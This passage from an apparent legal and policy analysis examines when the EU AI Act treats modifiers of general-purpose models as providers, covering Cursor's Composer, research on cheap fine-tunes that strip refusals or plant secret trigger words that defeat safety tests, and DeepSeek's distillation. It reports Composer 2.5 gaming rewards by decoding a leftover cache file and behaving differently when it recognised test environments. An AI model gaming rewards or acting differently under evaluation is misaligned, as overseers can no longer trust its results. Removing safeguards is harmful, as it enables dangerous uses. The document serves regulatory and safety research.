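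On these figures, Kimi K2.5 was below the systemic-risk threshold of 10^25 FLOP when Cursor took it, unless Moonshot's uncounted training was very large. Cursor's added training then took it well past the threshold. Cursor used far more than a third of the original training compute, so the gap the Commission left for modifiers who cross the threshold with a small addition does not arise here. Cursor would be the provider of Composer, and the presumption of systemic risk would apply to the model.

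Fireworks' part in the training doesn't change who the modifier is. Fireworks ran the servers on which Composer generated its attempts, while Cursor did the training and sent Fireworks the updated weights. If the modifier is whoever controlled the weights, then it is Cursor.

Cursor also trains Composer on its interactions with real users and releases improved versions several times a day. Once Cursor is a provider, the lifecycle rule covers this later training too, so the boundaries between versions matter little.

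### Whether generated text counts

Because Kimi K2.5 is an ordinary base model, the narrower definition of training compute applies. Cursor could argue that this definition excludes the compute Composer used to generate its attempts during reinforcement learning.

The argument removes less compute than one might expect. Cassano said inefficient software had caused the myth that reinforcement learning uses far more compute to generate text than to learn from it. Training on a token takes about three times the arithmetic of generating it, so in theory a company needs one chip for generation for every three it uses for training. If the company learns from every attempt, generation is about a quarter of the total.

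If everything Cursor added was reinforcement learning, and its percentages included the compute used for generation, leaving out a quarter of the added compute would reduce Composer 2's added training from 3 times the base to 2.25 times, and Composer 2.5's from 5.7 times to about 4.3. To get below one third of the base model's compute, Cursor would have to exclude 89 percent of the added compute for Composer 2 and 94 percent for Composer 2.5. The total that decides systemic risk uses the cumulative definition, under which generation should count anyway.

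If a smaller company's reinforcement learning used total compute equal to 40 percent of the base model's, the same exclusion would reduce the figure to 30 percent, which is below the criterion.

### Whether a coding model is general-purpose

Cursor's best argument is probably that Composer isn't a general-purpose model. Sanger told Bloomberg that it "won't help you do your taxes" and could not write poems. Cassano described the aim as devoting all of the model's capacity to software engineering inside Cursor. If Cursor had narrowed Kimi that far, it would not be providing a general-purpose model, and neither tier of duties would apply to it.

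Under the European Commission's indicative criterion, Composer would ordinarily count as a general-purpose model, because it generates language and its estimated compute is more than 200 times the threshold of 10^23 FLOP. Cursor would have to show that Composer is an exception.

The base model could already answer science questions, solve competition mathematics and interpret video. Training on code may have weakened those abilities but is unlikely to have erased them. Sanger told Bloomberg that Cursor trained the model only on code, but the technical report describes a mixture dominated by code, and Cassano mentioned web data and world knowledge. The AI Office could quickly check Sanger's remark by asking Composer to do something unrelated to code, such as write a poem. Software engineering also involves a wide range of tasks. Composer answers questions, writes plans and searches the web,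 and Cursor offers tools for customers to build their own agents on it.

A specialised model can also be dangerous. Someone who can repair software can often find ways to break it, and Kimi K2.5 already succeeded on 41 percent of tasks when Moonshot tested it on finding known security flaws in real programs. If specialisation exempted Composer from the rules, its provider would have no safety duties for a model with stronger coding abilities than its base, while the provider of a chatbot with the same abilities and compute would have them.

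Cursor could instead accept that Composer is general-purpose and try to rebut the presumption of systemic risk by arguing that the model is not among the most advanced. Its advertising makes that harder to argue. Cursor's *Composer*, the current product page, describes "frontier-level coding" and puts Composer 2.5 at 79.8 percent on SWE-bench Multilingual, between OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at 77.8 and Claude Opus 4.7 at 80.5. But Cursor could point to Terminal-Bench, where Composer 2.5 scored 69.3 percent against GPT-5.5's 82.7, and to weaker performance outside programming, if it has evidence of that. The argument will get easier as newer models raise the standard.

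### Selling a model only inside one's own product

Cursor doesn't publish Composer's weights, and customers can use the model only through Cursor's own products and tools. This doesn't keep Composer off the market, because under recital 97 of the Act, a provider that builds its own model into its own system and sells that system has also placed the model on the market. Cursor charges for Composer by the token and has more than a million daily users, some of whom are presumably in the EU.

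Andrš (2026) goes further in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, arguing that the Act may cover even models that a company uses only internally. That question is harder, but Cursor's case does not depend on it.

### The duties that would follow

If none of these arguments succeeds, both tiers of duties have applied to Cursor since it released Composer 2, which came out too late to qualify for the transition period. The company should have notified the Commission and met the safety duties in Article 55. Composer 2.5 was still on sale in December 2026, four months after the Commission gained its enforcement powers.

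Some of the behaviour Cursor found during training shows why the safety duties might belong with the modifier. As Composer 2.5 improved, it found ways to earn rewards without doing the task as intended. In one case, it found a leftover cache file and decoded its format to recover part of the code it was supposed to rewrite. In another, it decompiled a program to reconstruct an interface. Cursor caught these cases with automated monitoring. Cassano said the model could sometimes recognise a simulated environment and behaved differently there than in real use, which would make a safety test less reliable. Moonshot could not have assessed any of this when it released Kimi K2.5, because the behaviour came from training that Cursor did later.

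The public summary of training content is the easiest duty for outsiders to check. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, lists the data that Cursor added in pre-training and fine-tuning as undisclosed. The technical report describes the general kinds of data, but the Act requires a more systematic account of what Cursor added.

Cursor may not remain a modifier for long. Cassano said the company started from an open model because that was the fastest way to get something useful to customers, and that he hoped later versions would be entirely its own. Cursor has since said it is training a much larger model from scratch with SpaceXAI, SpaceX's AI business, using ten times as much total compute. If the comparison is with Composer 2.5, that would be nearly 4 × 10^26 FLOP.

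The two companies also trained Grok 4.5 together, which SpaceXAI launched in July 2026 (Axios, *Scoop*, 2026). Cursor contributed trillions of tokens of data, and it added safeguards to its product because of the model's cybersecurity abilities. SpaceX completed its purchase of Cursor's parent company on 14 August, according to *Cursor更名Grok Build* (2026) on the Chinese news site 凤凰网. It renamed the editor Grok Build on 30 November (Bonifacic, *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified*, 2026). The one-third criterion no longer matters for models that the combined company trains from scratch.

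### What a regulator could have seen

The public learned that Composer 2 was built on Kimi K2.5 because Cursor forgot to hide the model's name. A regulator that relied on such mistakes would miss more careful modifiers. With access to Composer's weights, the AI Office could probably have recognised Kimi K2.5, since anyone can download the original for comparison. But the weights do not show how much compute was used to change them. The modifier makes the initial calculation of that compute itself. To check it, the AI Office would need training logs or hardware records, and it would first need a reason to ask for them.

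Cursor had a commercial reason for volunteering its figures. VentureBeat put the company's value at nearly $30 billion and linked that value to its claim to be an AI research company. In March, Cursor's omission of the base model supported that claim. Once the base model was known, the large share of added compute supported it instead. The percentage that impresses investors also makes Cursor a provider under the European guidelines. A company more worried about the guidelines than about its reputation for research could publish no percentage.

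Hiding the base model would not have freed Cursor from the safety duties, because the compute it added to Composer 2 exceeds 10^25 FLOP on its own. But hiding the base could help a smaller modifier avoid those duties if its total compute passes the threshold only when the base model's compute is included. It also makes inherited faults harder to trace. If researchers had found a serious vulnerability in Kimi K2.5 on the day Composer 2 appeared, Cursor's customers could not have known that it might affect the model they were using to write software.

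## Small fine-tunes that remove a model's safeguards

The one-third criterion easily covers a modifier like Cursor, which added several times the base model's compute. But some of the most dangerous changes to a model take almost no compute. Developers usually train a model to refuse only after pre-training, so a model that refuses to help with a weapon may still have the relevant knowledge. A little more training can undo the refusals, sometimes unintentionally.

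### The first experiments

*Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (Qi, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) measured how little training it took to remove a model's safeguards. The team fine-tuned Meta's open-weight Llama-2-7b-Chat and, through OpenAI's online service, the closed GPT-3.5 Turbo. After each round of training, they gave the model 330 harmful instructions that it had not seen, covering 11 kinds of use that the companies' policies prohibit. GPT-4 graded the answers from 1 to 5 for harmfulness. The table gives the share of answers with the worst grade before and after training. The starting rates vary because the team used different standing instructions with each data set.

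| Training data | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Llama-2-7b-Chat |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 harmful examples | 1.8% → 88.8% | 0.3% → 50.0% |
| 100 harmful examples | 1.8% → 91.8% | 0.3% → 80.0% |
| 10 examples that teach obedience, with no harmful content | 0% → 87.3% | 0% → 68.2% |
| Alpaca (harmless instructions) | 5.5% → 31.8% | 0.3% → 16.1% |
| Dolly (harmless instructions) | 4.5% → 23.9% | 0.6% → 12.1% |

Training on the ten harmful examples cost less than $0.20 on OpenAI's service and took five updates to Llama's weights. The models then complied with harmful requests very different from the examples, so Qi and colleagues suspected that safety training had changed the models only superficially.

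The Alpaca and Dolly results are the worrying ones for ordinary companies, because developers use these public data sets to make models better at following instructions. Training on them may make a model forget its safety training, or teach it to be helpful at the expense of caution. Mixing safety examples into Alpaca lowered GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate of harmful responses from 31.8 percent to about 20, still well above the rate before fine-tuning, so a firm can take this sensible precaution and still end up with a less safe model than it started with.

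Testing a model after fine-tuning would catch many accidental losses of safeguards, but a dishonest modifier can get around a test. Qi and colleagues trained a version of GPT-3.5 Turbo whose answers received the worst score for harmfulness on 4.2 percent of the test instructions. When they added a few secret words to the same instructions, the rate rose to 63.3 percent.

*The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) argues that restricting the release of weights does not fix the underlying weakness, because the attack also worked on a closed model. The paper is right about the weakness, but a company that sells fine-tuning as a service can inspect the customer's data, test the result and close the account, none of which it can do once somebody has downloaded the weights.

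### Newer models and proposed defences

Those models are now old, and researchers have since proposed dozens of ways to make safeguards harder to remove. In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested 21 open-weight models of up to 8 billion parameters from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families. Five were versions of Llama that other researchers had hardened against tampering. The team tried nine kinds of tampering on each model and ran an automated search for the most effective settings. They scored the answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1, according to how fully and convincingly the model complied.

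The modified model also had to keep at least 90 percent of its score on a general knowledge test. Without that condition, an attack can look successful when it has only produced a damaged model that complies with every request but answers few questions correctly.

All 21 models failed, with the most effective attack on each raising its harmfulness score above 0.74. The undefended models with 7 to 8 billion parameters reached 0.86 to 0.90. Size gave no protection in a smaller trial on larger models, where 64 harmful examples were enough to bring Qwen3-32B to 0.86 and the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 to 0.93. Harmless fine-tuning also raised the scores, but by less.

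The defences did poorly. One defence, TAR, lowered the worst-case score by 0.12, but the hardened model scored only about 18 percent on the knowledge test, compared with 45 percent for the ordinary version. Another, CRL, made almost no difference against deliberate attacks but reduced the average score after harmless fine-tuning from 0.35 to 0.26. Some defences also helped against a deliberately weak attack, with few training steps and only 2 percent harmful data. They may be more useful for protecting careless companies than for stopping determined attackers.

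Hossain and colleagues note that developers of defences often report that their methods withstand thousands of steps of hostile training. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that the best methods withstand only several hundred steps when outside researchers test them.

*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) reports that developers have fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable their safeguards. Modified open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material.

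Someone who wants an unsafe model therefore needn't know how to train one. The safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI describe in a joint framework (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, 2026) how a skilled team strips out a model's safeguards and re-releases it for ordinary users to download. They add that the largest models take substantial compute and expertise to fine-tune and run, which limits direct tampering to well-resourced groups. This offers some protection, but a single group can make an unsafe model available to others by publishing it.

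### OpenAI's attack on its own model

The most thorough test by a developer is the one OpenAI ran before releasing the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b in August 2025. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) assumed an attacker with strong technical skills and millions of dollars to spend on computing, but without the means to build a comparable model from scratch. They then fine-tuned the model as such an attacker might, using OpenAI's own reinforcement learning software.

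Researchers first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests. Refusals fell to nearly zero, and the model kept its abilities on tests such as graduate-level science questions. They then tried to make it as capable as possible in biology, using web browsing and expert data, and in cybersecurity, using 264 challenges from hacking competitions.

This second stage raised biology scores substantially, partly because the model had stopped refusing. The modified model beat OpenAI's closed model o3 by one point on one internal biology test and did worse on the others. In tests by the non-profit SecureBio, the two performed about equally. The cybersecurity training achieved little. The original model had never refused those tasks, and it failed for more general reasons, such as managing its time badly and giving up on promising approaches.

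According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's internal safety advisers concluded that even the modified model did not reach "High" capability in either field. In biology, a model at that level could give novices meaningful help in creating known threats. Wallace and colleagues found that other open-weight models already scored about as well on most of the biology tests without any hostile training. However, they warned that a series of releases could add a lot of risk even if each one added only a little.

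OpenAI could defend the release because the model was not capable enough to cross the company's threshold even without its safeguards, not because the safeguards would last. That argument gets weaker as open-weight models improve. In July 2026 the British and American government institutes for AI security tested Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 shortly before its planned open-weight release. In one of ten attempts, it completed a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. The network had no active defenders, and the leading American models did much better. But Kimi K3's safeguards did nothing to stop it from attempting offensive operations, according to the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), so someone modifying the model for cyberattacks would have had few effective safeguards to remove.

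Casper and colleagues identify OpenAI's gpt-oss as the only frontier open-weight model whose developer is known to have reported hostile fine-tuning tests before release.

### Leaving the knowledge out

Since refusals are easy to remove, a developer might instead try to keep the model from learning dangerous material. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens each. For some of the models, they first filtered out text related to biological threats. One filter removed every document flagged by a list of keywords, which took out 8 to 9 percent of documents. A less strict version used a small classifier to decide which flagged documents to remove, and this added less than 1 percent to the compute used for training.

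The filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered one on unrelated subjects, but no better than chance on the harder version of a test of biothreat-related knowledge. The team then attacked them with 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 305 million tokens of the kind of text that had been filtered out. The models resisted this far better than models with safeguards added after training, which earlier attacks had generally undone within several hundred steps. Fine-tuning on Wikipedia articles did not restore the knowledge, although the same harmless training quickly defeated a leading post-training defence.

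The attack took 17 hours on two Nvidia H200 chips. At $3 an hour for each chip, that would cost about $100. Set beside the base model's training, it comes to

305 million ÷ 550 billion ≈ 0.055 percent

A modifier of this model would meet the one-third criterion after training on about 183 billion tokens, 600 times as many as the attack used. The attack was itself unusually large, and the model was designed to resist it. Removing refusals from an ordinary model takes much less training.

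Lowering the compute threshold would not solve the problem, because a threshold low enough to catch an attacker who removes a model's safeguards would also catch a great many harmless projects. A firm that fine-tunes a model on its own documents can easily use more tokens than the attacker. The two differ in the content of their data and its effect on the model, which a FLOP count does not measure.

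A filtered model can still use dangerous information supplied in a document or through a search tool, and no defence that O'Brien and colleagues tried withstood fine-tuning combined with such documents. According to Casper and colleagues, filtering seems to work for whole fields of knowledge but not for tendencies such as toxicity or the willingness to refuse. They leave open whether it can work where useful and harmful abilities overlap, as in cybersecurity.

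The details of the filter also matter a lot. OpenAI roughly halved several biology data sets when it trained gpt-oss, but the model still did about as well in biology as a comparable OpenAI model trained without this reduction.

Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, later tried to strengthen the method by filtering medical text out of the pre-training data and also training the model against medical knowledge during pre-training. For a model with a billion parameters, an attacker needed more than 20 times as many tokens to regain the knowledge as with filtering alone. If the same factor applied to the Deep Ignorance models, which nobody has shown, the attack would still amount to only about 1.1 percent of the original training.

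*The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) found that removing viral proteins from pretraining data weakened larger protein models more than smaller ones on viral tasks, without harming performance on other tasks. The paper still describes robust safeguards for open-weight models as an unsolved problem. Developers should also be careful not to treat a successful filter as a guarantee, because *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) reports that two models with identical behaviour can differ in how easily an attacker restores what is missing.

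### Who answers below the threshold

The Dutch firm that fine-tuned an American laboratory's model on medical notes could have accidentally weakened the model's refusals. The firm used far less than a third of the original training compute, so it would ordinarily have no duty to document the change or test for it. The laboratory has a provider's duties, but it may never learn that the Dutch firm exists. Tse and colleagues acknowledge that developers of open-weight models cannot see when someone has removed the models' safeguards.

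*On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) points out that modifications can make rules for original developers ineffective, because the modifier may undo the measures the rules required. Original developers cannot predict every change that others will make, and modifiers may know too little about the base model to recognise a risk they have created.

According to the law firm Orrick, neither the Act nor the guidelines settle who is responsible for a modification below the threshold or who must update the documentation. Orrick infers that, without a rule, responsibility stays with the original provider, even for changes made by others. A provider's duties last for the model's whole lifecycle, and the official documentation templates call for information about modified and fine-tuned models.

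This rule would be difficult for providers because the Act does not require modifiers to tell them anything. Orrick advises providers to write reporting duties, audit rights and compensation for fines into their contracts. Companies can do this when they negotiate a commercial licence, but a laboratory that puts its weights on a public website cannot negotiate with everyone who downloads them. Licence terms that restrict modification could also disqualify it from the open-source exemption.

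The legal basis for Orrick's reading is also uncertain. The lifecycle rule in the guidelines covers training by the original provider or on its behalf, and is hard to extend to training by unrelated parties. Hacker and Holweg instead argue that the original provider should generally not be liable for risks that arise only from a customer's use or customisation, unless it failed to give adequate instructions or warnings. They suggest keeping a copy of the base model so that investigators can run the same test on both versions. If only the modified version shows the problem, the modification is the likely cause. This is easy for open-weight models, since the original remains available.

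Orrick mentions an exception, drawn from the Commission's Blue Guide, under which a modifier that markets the model under its own name may count as the provider, however small its change. Taken literally, the exception would cover almost everyone who publishes a fine-tuned model, since people normally use their own name or their company's. This is hard to reconcile with the Commission's assurance that modifiers become providers only in exceptional circumstances.

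### Whether a small change can be significant

A better argument for holding the modifier responsible is that, under the guidelines, a significant change in systemic risk is enough to make a modifier a provider, and the one-third criterion is only indicative. If someone takes a systemic-risk model that refuses to help with biological weapons and publishes a version that does help, the risk to the public has surely changed significantly, so the amount of compute should not matter. The modifier would be the provider of a new systemic-risk model and would have to assess and mitigate its risks. This would come close to prohibiting models whose whole purpose is to have no safeguards.

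The modifier would have two good replies. The first is that the Commission's FAQ ties provider status to the one-third criterion. The second is that systemic risk, as the Act defines it, comes from a model's high-impact capabilities, and removing refusals adds none. The Commission itself treats safeguards only as a way to manage systemic risk. On that reasoning, the risk was there before the modification, and the modifier has stopped managing it.

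The second reply goes too far, because if systemic risk could change only when capabilities did, the Commission would have had no reason to list the two separately. The argument that the duties apply to the modifier seems at least reasonable, and a clear statement from the Commission would make it much stronger. Without one, a regulator would be imposing the heaviest duties in this part of the Act on the basis of an undefined word.

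Even if the argument succeeded, it would help mainly with systemic-risk models. If the base model is not one of these, a modifier who became a provider would usually have only documentation and copyright duties. They could remove every safeguard, describe the training accurately and still comply. The AI Office would also have to find the modifier, who may be an anonymous person outside the EU.

### Other EU laws that reach modifiers

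Under Article 25 of the AI Act, a company becomes the provider of a high-risk system if it substantially modifies one and the system remains high-risk, or if it gives another system a new purpose that makes it high-risk. A modification is substantial if it was not foreseen in the original assessment and affects compliance with the high-risk requirements, or if it changes the purpose for which the system was assessed. These rules do not depend on compute, so a very small fine-tune can be a substantial modification.

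If the Dutch firm turned its assistant into a tool for deciding which emergency patients to treat first, it would have to manage the system's risks and show that it was accurate and robust. Losing safeguards could then matter a great deal. Article 25 also requires the system's original provider to cooperate with the new provider and supply the necessary information, unless the original provider had clearly ruled out high-risk uses.

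But Article 25 doesn't apply to a general assistant whose refusals have been removed, because nobody publishes an uncensored chatbot for a high-risk use such as recruitment. The Digital Omnibus also postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

The ban on "nudification" apps has applied since 2 December 2026. It covers AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent. The ban applies regardless of the model's size or the amount of added training, so a company that fine-tunes an open-weight image model for this purpose and sells it as an app is covered even if it used little compute.

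The ban applies less clearly to someone who publishes only the modified weights, because it covers AI systems and the Act treats weights without an interface as a model. The Act does not cover private individuals who use such a model for personal purposes, though national criminal law may well apply to them. The ban also does not address help with cyberattacks or biological weapons.

The revised Product Liability Directive governs compensation for harm. It applies to products, expressly including software, that reach the market after 9 December 2026. An injured person has to prove that a product was defective and caused the damage, but not that anyone was negligent. Someone who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control and then makes it available counts as its manufacturer. This rule makes little difference to the Dutch firm's liability, since the firm already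 sells its own product, but it has more effect on a company that alters another developer's software and offers the result commercially.

Under the directive, a modification is substantial if it counts as substantial under product safety rules. Where those rules set no threshold, the modification must change the product's original performance, purpose or type in a way that the manufacturer did not foresee in its risk assessment, and it must also create a new hazard, change the nature of the hazard or increase the risk. Removing safeguards increases the risk. But a modifier could argue that the change was foreseeable, because so many experiments have shown that fine-tuning can remove refusals that a careful developer should mention this in its risk assessment.

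Hacker and Holweg want the two regimes to match, so that whoever becomes a new provider under the AI Act also becomes a new manufacturer under the directive. This would spare companies two separate tests. But if the Commission's one-third criterion alone decided both questions, a small fine-tune that removed safeguards would fall outside both regimes. Hacker and Holweg avoid that result by including risk in their own test.

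A modifier that counts as a manufacturer can still escape liability by proving that the defect lies in a part of the product it did not affect. This is much harder to prove for a fine-tuned neural network than for a car with replaced brakes, because fine-tuning may alter weights throughout the model. Comparing the modified model with the original would help.

People can claim compensation under the directive for death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property and the loss of data not used professionally. The directive does not cover discrimination, breaches of privacy or purely financial losses. It also exempts free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. A hobbyist who strips the safeguards from an open-weight model and gives the result away under an open-source licence is therefore likely to be exempt, however many people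 download the model.

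## DeepSeek's distilled models: large gains from little training

A small amount of fine-tuning can add abilities as well as remove safeguards. In January 2025 the Chinese developer DeepSeek released R1, a model that reasons step by step before it answers. It also released six smaller models, which it had made by fine-tuning open-weight models from Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama families on R1's answers.

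This way of passing on abilities is called distillation. A student model learns from a stronger model, called the parent or teacher. In the classic form, the student learns to match the probabilities that the parent assigns to every possible next token, so the developer needs access to those probabilities. DeepSeek used a simpler form, in which the student trains on the parent's finished answers. Anyone who can question a model and save its replies can do the same.

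### How DeepSeek trained the students

*DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes how DeepSeek collected the training examples. The company had an intermediate version of R1 answer each of a large set of questions several times, and kept only answers that were correct, readable and in a single language. This produced about 600,000 examples, nearly all in mathematics and programming. Another 200,000 or so, on subjects such as writing and translation, came from the process DeepSeek had used to train its earlier model V3.

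The team then fine-tuned each student on the whole collection two or three times over. It did no reinforcement learning on the students, although it thought this could have improved them substantially.

The paper gives no scores for the students' base models before distillation, but it does compare two versions of the same 32-billion-parameter Qwen model. DeepSeek distilled R1 into one and trained the other with reinforcement learning for more than 10,000 steps. The table gives the percentage of problems each model solved on a single try.

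| Model | AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | LiveCodeBench (programming) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o, May 2024 version | 9.3 | 49.9 | 32.9 |
| Qwen 32B, reinforcement learning only | 47.0 | 55.0 | 40.2 |
| Qwen 32B, distilled from R1 | 72.6 | 62.1 | 57.2 |
| Qwen 7B, distilled from R1 | 55.5 | 49.1 | 37.6 |
| R1 | 79.8 | 71.5 | 65.9 |

The distilled 32-billion-parameter model came close to R1 in mathematics and clearly beat the version trained by reinforcement learning. The distilled model saw 800,000 examples at most three times each, while the other version learned from more than 5 million of its own answers. The 7-billion-parameter student scored 55.5 percent on AIME. The closest thing to a "before" score is the 7.9 percent achieved by a Qwen mathematics model of the same size but from the previous generation, so some of the gain must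 come from the newer base.

The leading models have since far surpassed these scores, but *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026), a survey, still describes the method as a way to give ordinary models R1's reasoning without running reinforcement learning on them. The important point for the one-third criterion is how little training the students needed.

### How much compute the students needed

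According to Guo and colleagues, the collection had 804,745 examples with an average length of 5,355 tokens. Assuming three passes, each student trained on

804,745 × 5,355 × 3 ≈ 12.9 billion tokens

For the 32-billion-parameter student, the Commission's formula gives

6 × 32 billion × 12.9 billion ≈ 2.5 × 10^21 FLOP

Alibaba has said it trained the Qwen2.5 family on up to 18 trillion tokens. At that figure, training the base model took about 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP, and DeepSeek's training added 0.07 percent to that. To meet the one-third criterion, a modifier would have to train this model on 6 trillion tokens, more than 460 times as many as DeepSeek used. The exact size of Alibaba's data set hardly matters, because DeepSeek would have met the criterion only if Alibaba had trained the base model on less than about 39 billion tokens.

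R1 itself shows something similar, and this time the paper gives a score from before the training. An early version called R1-Zero scored 15.6 percent on AIME at the start of reinforcement learning and reached 77.9 percent. The run took 101,000 hours of chip time. If the chips achieved half their peak speed, that is roughly 5 percent of the compute used to train DeepSeek-V3-Base, the model it started from. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025) cites a higher outside estimate for all of R1's post-training, about a fifth of the total compute, or a quarter of the pre-training compute. DeepSeek was not a modifier, because it was training its own model, but an outside company that turned V3 into R1 would have stayed below the one-third threshold on either estimate.

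### Which compute the guidelines count

Distillation uses compute to train the parent model, to generate examples with it, and to train the student on those examples. Most of the European Commission's rules on these uses are part of its cumulative definition of training compute. They therefore affect the 10^25 presumption. They apparently also affect the one-third criterion when the base is a systemic-risk model, but not when it is an ordinary one.

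| Compute | One-third criterion, ordinary base | One-third criterion, systemic-risk base | 10^25 presumption |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fine-tuning the student | Counted | Counted | Counted |
| Generating examples that are not public, including discarded ones | Apparently not counted | Counted | Counted |
| Generating examples that are public | Not counted | Not counted | Not counted |
| Training the parent | Not counted | Not counted | Not counted |
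| Earlier training of weights that the developer reuses or merges | Part of the base figure | Part of the base figure | Counted |

Qwen 32B was an ordinary model, so DeepSeek's added compute is the 0.07 percent already calculated. Including the compute used to generate the training examples would not have changed the result. DeepSeek spent about 5,000 chip-hours creating the data. At the speed the Commission assumes for a closely related Nvidia chip, this comes to at most about 9 × 10^21 FLOP, more than three times the compute used to train the student. Data creation and training together would be only a third of one percent of the base model's compute.

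The compute needed to generate examples depends on the size of the parent, so it is a larger share of the base model's training compute when the student is small. For the smallest Qwen student, with 1.5 billion parameters, generating the same data set would take about 5 percent of that compute. If the criterion counted generation for ordinary models too, a company could become a provider mainly because it had used a large parent or discarded many answers, and neither is a good measure of how far the student has changed.

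In a study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, Erben and colleagues instead propose counting only compute that updates the final model's parameters or creates inputs that depend on that model's current state. Compute used to match a parent model's probabilities during training would count, but compute used to generate a collection of written answers that many student models could reuse would not. This would exclude DeepSeek's 5,000 hours even from the cumulative total.

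The Commission leaves out public synthetic data because developers may be unable to tell it from other public data. Read literally, this gives a company close to a threshold an odd incentive to publish the examples it has generated, since it then no longer has to count the compute used to generate them.

Leaving out the parent's training is easier to defend. If it counted, every student of a systemic-risk parent would pass 10^25 FLOP, however weak the student was. DeepSeek's smallest student solved only 16.9 percent of the problems on LiveCodeBench. But the exclusion means a student can get much of its ability from compute that is counted only for the parent.

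### Whether compute can stand in for "significant change"

The Commission is probably right that a third more training changes a model significantly. But its rule also treats everyone who uses less training than that as having made no significant change. To justify this, the Commission would need to show that less training leaves a model much as it was, and the distilled models are strong evidence against that.

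The European Commission admits that compute is an "imperfect proxy" for generality and capabilities. It defends using compute because it is easy to estimate, but treats the criterion as only indicative and says its approach may change with the technology. Its guidelines provide for using benchmarks to decide whether a model has high-impact capabilities, and possibly whether it is general-purpose, but don't mention benchmarks in the test for modifiers.

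This choice is practical, partly because a company can estimate compute before training but learns how capable the model is only afterwards. Erben and colleagues add that outsiders can check compute from hardware records without seeing trade secrets. Test scores are easier to inflate, even by accident. DeepSeek removed training texts that shared a run of ten words with a test question, but it acknowledges that reworded questions could have remained.

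A defender of the criterion could also argue that distillation mostly brings out abilities the base model already had. Guo and colleagues think that pre-trained models have substantial untapped potential for reasoning. After fine-tuning on the same data, the 8-billion-parameter Llama model scored 50.4 percent on AIME and the 70-billion-parameter model scored 70.0 percent, so the original training clearly mattered. But I don't expect this argument to persuade a regulator concerned with risk.

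What people can do with a model depends on the problems it solves in practice, so an ability that nobody could get it to use before is new to them.

Erben and colleagues, who advise the Commission, give its critics some support. They found that the link between compute and capability has weakened, and that compute predicts average performance across many tasks better than performance on any single task. They cite an experiment in which a model with 1.3 billion parameters went from 45 to 68 percent on a test of school mathematics after training that used about 2 percent of the original compute. They recommend compute thresholds for identifying the 10 to 20 most advanced models, which is very different from measuring how much a modifier has changed a model.

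The think tank CERRE (2025) warns that compute may quickly become a poor proxy for risk as distillation and fine-tuning improve. In *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, Pistillo and Villalobos (2025) call distillation a potential loophole. They suggest that US rules count the compute added by fine-tuning once it exceeds 15 percent of the original compute, because they found a statistically significant gain in performance at about that point. For distilled models, they suggest that regulators account for a compute saving of up to tenfold.

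Under either repair, DeepSeek's distilled models would still not count as modified models. The 15 percent threshold is about 200 times the 0.07 percent that DeepSeek added to Qwen 32B's training compute, and multiplying the added compute by ten raises that share only to 0.7 percent. Applying the factor of ten to the distilled model's entire training would overcount, putting the model at about 3.5 × 10^25 FLOP, well into the systemic-risk range, although most of that training had nothing to do with R1.

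The alternative is to measure the change itself. *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models* (Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues, 2025), another study for the Joint Research Centre, describes two ways to do so. One estimates the original and modified models' ability levels in four broad areas of thinking and adds up the differences. The other compares their answers question by question and produces an agreement score between −1 and 1. The researchers prefer the first because general-purpose models are defined by their range of abilities. They would use compute only as a cheaper substitute, once experiments had shown how well it predicts changes in behaviour.

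Even this method might not settle DeepSeek's case, because the preferred measure responds to broad changes and may miss improvement in only a few kinds of task. Three quarters of DeepSeek's examples were mathematics or programming. Pacchiardi and colleagues also leave the threshold to policymakers, and a low one would turn many small developers into providers, which the Commission wants to avoid. Still, running the same tests before and after fine-tuning would at least detect a jump like the one DeepSeek achieved, which any compute ratio high enough to exempt ordinary fine-tuning would miss.

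### The distiller and the parent's provider

Distillation changes only the student model, so DeepSeek modified Qwen and Llama but not R1. The one-third criterion therefore compares the compute DeepSeek added with the compute used to train those Qwen and Llama models. If another company had distilled R1 into Qwen, that company would have been the modifier, and DeepSeek would have had no new duties as R1's provider.

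A developer can also train a student model from scratch on a parent model's answers. The developer is then the provider of a new model, not a modifier of an existing one, and its duties depend on the compute used to train the student. The compute used to train the parent doesn't count toward that total, so the student could come close to the abilities of a systemic-risk model while staying below the 10^25 FLOP threshold. The Commission could still designate the student as a systemic-risk model, but it would first have to notice what the student can do.

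A provider's safety work on a model doesn't automatically carry over to models distilled from it. DeepSeek took its reasoning examples from a version of R1 that had not yet gone through the final round of reinforcement learning, which rewarded harmless answers. The distilled models had no such round, though some of the general examples may have taught them to refuse harmful requests.

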